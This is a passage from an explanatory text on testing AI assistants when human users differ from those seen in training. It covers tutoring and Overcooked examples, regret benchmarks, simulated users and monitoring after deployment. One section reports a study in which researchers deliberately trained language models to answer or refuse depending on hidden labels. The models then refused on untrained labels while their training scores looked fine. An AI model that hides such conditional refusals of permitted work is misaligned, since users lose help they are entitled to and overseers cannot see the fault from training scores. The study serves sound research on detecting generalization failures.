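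*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure in the soup-making game Overcooked. An assistant had trained with varied artificial partners, but all of them were trying to make onion soup. When a person collected only tomatoes, the assistant ignored this and spoiled the soup by adding onions. Testing on a random split of the artificial partners would have missed the problem, because the held-out partners would also have been trying to make onion soup.

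The designer should then change the starting states in one test and the dynamics in another. The table shows the regret of the two-observation tutor, which gives a full explanation only after two warning signs.

| | Warning signs mean what they did in training | Warning signs have the reverse meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix (10% hold the misconception) | 0.043 | 0.307 |
| New mix (60% hold the misconception) | 0.179 | 0.563 |

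A designer who changed both at once would see regret rise from 0.043 to 0.563 without learning that the reversed signs cause most of the increase. In a simulator, the designer can easily change one thing at a time. With real people, the designer can use the check for shared dynamics to tell which kind of change has occurred.

Finally, the designer should report the results for each state as well as the average. The tutor's regret is 0.288 for students with the misconception (M) and 0.016 for students who know the procedure (K). If the dynamics stay the same, the average for any mix of students can be calculated from these two numbers. When a share m of students have the misconception, average regret is 0.016 + 0.272m, so the claim that it stays below 0.2 holds until m reaches about 68 per cent.

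Measuring the average payoff separately for each state requires enough students in each. Among 300 students from the old school, only about 30 would hold the misconception, so the margin of error on their average payoff would be about 0.14. With 150 students in each state, the margin would be 0.06.

Averages can hide large differences between real users too. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people used an AI agent for online shopping tasks such as returning an order. The agent succeeded in 45.2 per cent of tasks with participants in the United States, but the rate was 50.6 per cent for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although the second comes from only 22 people.

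### Finding the cause of a loss

To find out why a policy loses value, the designer can compare it with three others on the same students. In the new school, with two observations, the results are:

| Policy | Average payoff | Shortfall from the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the evidence and answers everyone briefly | 0.400 | 0.301 |
| Trained policy | 0.701 | 0.102 |
| Best policy for the new mix | 0.803 | 0.077 |
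| State-informed benchmark | 0.880 | – |

The tutor gains 0.301 by using the evidence. It loses 0.102 because its prior comes from the old school, and the designer can address this loss by changing the training mix or supplying a new prior. It loses another 0.077 because two observations often leave the student's state uncertain. No policy could avoid this loss without more evidence, which a better exercise or a question could provide.

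A trained policy that does only as well as the one that ignores the evidence is probably not using the history. If it does worse, it is probably misreading the evidence, as with the reversed warning signs, where it earns 0.317.

The policy that ignores the evidence should keep the training prior. With the new mix as its prior, it would explain to every student in this school and earn 0.72, slightly more than the trained policy earns with two observations of the student's work.

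The tutor in the example is exactly optimal for the old mix, so the whole loss of 0.102 comes from its prior. With a neural network, part of the loss could come from imperfect learning. The designer can check for this by comparing the network with the best available policy on the old mix, where the network's prior is correct.

### When a benchmark can only be estimated

The four payoffs are exact because the example is small. In most applications, the designer has to estimate the best policy for the new mix by training one on that mix. The designer estimates the state-informed benchmark by training a policy that receives the human state as an input.

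Training often fails to find the best possible policy, so the estimated benchmark is too low and regret looks smaller than it is. For example, Yamin and colleagues' recurrent agent sometimes failed in the maze even when it was told the hidden condition. The designer should report regret against a trained benchmark as a probable minimum and, where possible, also give an upper limit, such as the tutor's maximum payoffs of 0.8 for M and 1 for K. If the trained policy clearly beats the estimated benchmark, the designer needs a better benchmark.

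In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a helper watches two simulated robots carry an object together. One robot has an unknown physical limit, such as a slow joint. The helper then replaces the other robot on a new task with obstacles, while the partner's limit and way of choosing actions stay the same. In all three types of carrying task, the helper performed nearly as well as a state-informed benchmark, which knew the true limit. But the helper interpreted the robots' actions with the same model of choice that had generated them, so the test does not show what happens when that model is wrong.

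### Why a good training score does not settle the matter

Two policies can earn the same reward in training and behave very differently elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models that show this. They put a label, A or B, in front of multiple-choice science questions and trained a small model on example answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, while Bob does the opposite. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

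The researchers next applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A and fell from 0.40 to zero on label B, although the questions were the same. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

A larger version had six labels and 20 policies, each answering on three labels and refusing on the other three. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F raised accuracy on those labels to about 60 per cent and reduced it to zero on B, C and E. Ten of the 20 policies answer on label A, so rewards on A alone could not have distinguished between those ten. Adding D would leave four candidates, and adding F as well leaves one.

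Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse an idealised mixture in which training changes only the weight w_i of each policy. If r_i is the average reward of policy i in training and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture, the score η_i that determines the weight changes at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i · (r_i − r̄)

Policies that earn less than the highest reward eventually disappear. Among policies that tie for the highest reward, the one with the largest initial weight gains weight relative to the others. The model's behaviour outside the training tasks can therefore depend on what it tended to do before this training began.

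Retraining on recent tasks may not solve the problem. In another experiment, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

These failures are artificial because the researchers taught the models to refuse. They got similar results with larger models, and with two different sets of questions in place of the labels, so the effect does not depend on one model or on explicit labels. The experiments do not measure how often ordinary training produces such policies, and Barzdukas and colleagues fairly call their work an "existence proof". The result is also consistent with the regret bound, since label B never appears in the reinforcement learning stage and C is infinite. A tutor could likewise learn to help only with the kinds of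 exercise it trained on, and its training score would not reveal this.

### Agents trained with copies of themselves

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration with people and introduced the simplified version of Overcooked that later studies used. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Both receive 20 points per soup. The game's five kitchens test different kinds of coordination, such as avoiding collisions in a narrow space or passing onions over a counter.

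Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other artificial agents. Another agent trained with a clone of human players, which the researchers fitted to about half of their recordings of people playing together. They fitted a second clone to the other half for testing.

The agents trained only with artificial partners scored very well with those partners, but with the test clone they struggled to match even an agent that just imitated people. The agent trained with a human clone did much better. Carroll and colleagues compared this agent with a "gold standard" agent trained with the test clone itself, whose score estimated the best possible performance with that partner. That score was lower than the score of two copies playing together, because the clone played worse than a copy. Using the copies' score as the benchmark would have overstated the agent's regret.

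In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with a human clone did significantly better overall than the others. It did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around the agents' habits. For example, one self-trained agent used only the top pot and waited for soup there while the person filled the bottom one.

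Mistaken expectations about another player are especially harmful when the players share a payoff. In a competitive game, a player who has planned for the worst can only benefit from an opponent's mistake. But in one of Carroll and colleagues' cooperative examples, an agent that expects its partner to play perfectly aims for a payoff of 8 and gets 1.

The study tests a change in the response model more than a change in hidden goals, since both players always wanted onion soup. The researchers also split their human recordings at random, so the test clone represented the same population as the training clone. In the later paper *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on varied conventions with a method called CoMeDi scored higher with 25 people in one kitchen than an expert human partner did. CoMeDi later failed with people who used tomatoes in Liang and colleagues'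 study, so a good result in one kitchen may not carry over to another.

### How well simulated users predict results with people

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so designers often use language models as test users. The most favourable evidence for this practice comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations in which people used AI assistants for maths tutoring or writing. For each conversation, the researchers created a simulated user with the same task. They then compared people's ratings of the assistants with a language model's ratings of the simulated conversations. In tutoring, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61 with basic simulators and 0.77 when the simulators had profiles of the users' knowledge and style.

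These profiles came from the real conversations that the simulators were meant to reproduce. The method therefore works for kinds of people the designer has already recorded, but the result is little evidence that it works for other kinds. A high correlation also means only that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so the simulated ratings could all be too high.

Testing with simulated users can also overstate an agent's success rate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Simulated customers complained less and gave more information at once. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. The automatic measure of success was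 also unreliable, since people rated as successful 70.6 per cent of the interactions it marked as failures.

Simulated users can give a roughly accurate estimate of an agent's average success but inaccurate estimates at particular levels of difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the agent's average success with simulated users was 50 per cent, close to the 45.2 per cent it achieved with Americans. But on tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people, and on tasks where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time with people. Some of this difference could be chance, because the tasks were sorted by difficulty using five simulated runs each. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time. The average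 error across difficulty levels was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7).

Simulated students are particularly bad at reproducing real students' mistakes. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, gave simulators the beginning of real maths tutoring chats and had them write the student's next message. When the real student made an error, four prompted simulators made the same error only 1 to 3 per cent of the time, and fine-tuned simulators 5 to 8 per cent. Training the fine-tuned simulators further, to raise their average score on seven measures of realism, lowered their rate. Even a perfect simulator would miss many errors, because students are partly unpredictable, but rates this low are a serious problem for testing how a tutor handles misconceptions.

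A simulated student also has to respond realistically to help. *StudentSim* (2026) scores whether its simulated students give the standard corrected answer after guidance. It leaves the question of what a particular student would do to studies with real students. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) recommends comparing simulated and real learners on the types of error they make, how long their misconceptions last and how they recover.

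Existing checks on user simulators miss important faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or accepting broken work. Three existing sets of checks each detected five or six faults, and none detected simulated users who favoured one agent. Zhou and colleagues' new set detected all ten, but they had designed it with these kinds of fault in mind. It was also much better at detecting a fault across many conversations than at identifying which conversations were faulty.

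Simulated users are therefore useful for comparing many versions of an assistant and finding obvious failures. Before making a claim about people, the designer should repeat a smaller set of tests with real users, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends, and report whether the ranking of the assistants stays the same. For the tutor, these tests should include enough students with each misconception to report results separately by misconception.

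### What to monitor in use

Tests before release cannot include every future mix of people, so the designer also has to watch for changes afterwards. The designer can track the error in predicting each person's next action, −log P(u | h), where P(u | h) is the probability the model gave to the action u that the person took. In the tutoring example, the average error on the first observation rises from 0.57 in the old school to 0.89 in the new one because the share of students who show a warning sign rises from 26 to 56 per cent. Carroll and colleagues found that their self-trained agents were poor models of what people would do, so tracking this error could have helped them detect the agents' failures early.

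The assistant's posteriors provide another check. If they barely move after many exercises, the exercises may not distinguish the states, or the assistant may not be using the answers. If the model is correct, individual posteriors should move, but their average across students should stay equal to the prior. In the old school, the tutor's average probability of M after two observations is 0.10, the same as its prior. In the new school, it is 0.29, so something has changed. If only the mix has changed, the designer can use 0.29 as the new prior, recalculate the posteriors and repeat until the average stops moving, which happens at the true share of 0.60.

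These checks can miss a change in what people's actions mean. If the warning signs have reversed, the designer could still remove the extra prediction error by assuming the wrong mix. The tutor can guard against this by giving a separate diagnostic test to a small random sample of students. Among those who showed two warning signs, 64 per cent should hold the misconception in the old school and 96 per cent in the new one. If the signs have reversed, only about 9 per cent will hold it.

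The designer should also track outcomes separately for each group. Suppose the agent succeeds with 33.4 per cent of users in a group that makes up a twentieth of the total, and with 52.1 per cent of all other users. The overall success rate is then 51.2 per cent, less than one point below the rate for the larger group. For a tutor, a good outcome measure is whether students can later solve a similar exercise without help, since they may be satisfied with an explanation that did not correct their misconception.

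### When to ask or hand over

An obvious rule is to ask a question whenever the posterior is uncertain, but a wrong prior can make an assistant confident when it should not be. A safer rule is to consider every mix that might plausibly occur and ask when the best action depends on which one is correct. If the share of students with the misconception could be anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent, the tutor's options after two observations are:

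| Warning signs | Probability of M if the share is 10% | Probability of M if the share is 60% | What the tutor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.09 | Answer briefly |
| One | 0.10 | 0.60 | Ask |
| Two | 0.64 | 0.96 | Explain fully |

Only 32 per cent of students show exactly one warning sign, whichever mix is correct. Suppose the assistant asks these students a diagnostic question that reveals their state and reduces the payoff by 0.10. In the old school, this rule lowers the average payoff from 0.937 to 0.930. In the new school, it raises the average payoff from 0.701 to 0.822, which is more than the best policy for that mix can achieve without asking.

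Asking a student a question does not help if the tutor will misinterpret the answer. When no state in the model makes the student's behaviour likely, or diagnostic tests keep contradicting the posteriors, the tutor should pass the student to a teacher. If no teacher is available, it can choose the help with the best worst-case result. Here that is a full explanation, which earns at least 0.6 with either kind of student, while a brief answer may earn nothing. If the tutor keeps handing over students from the same group, the designer should collect more data from that group and retrain the tutor.
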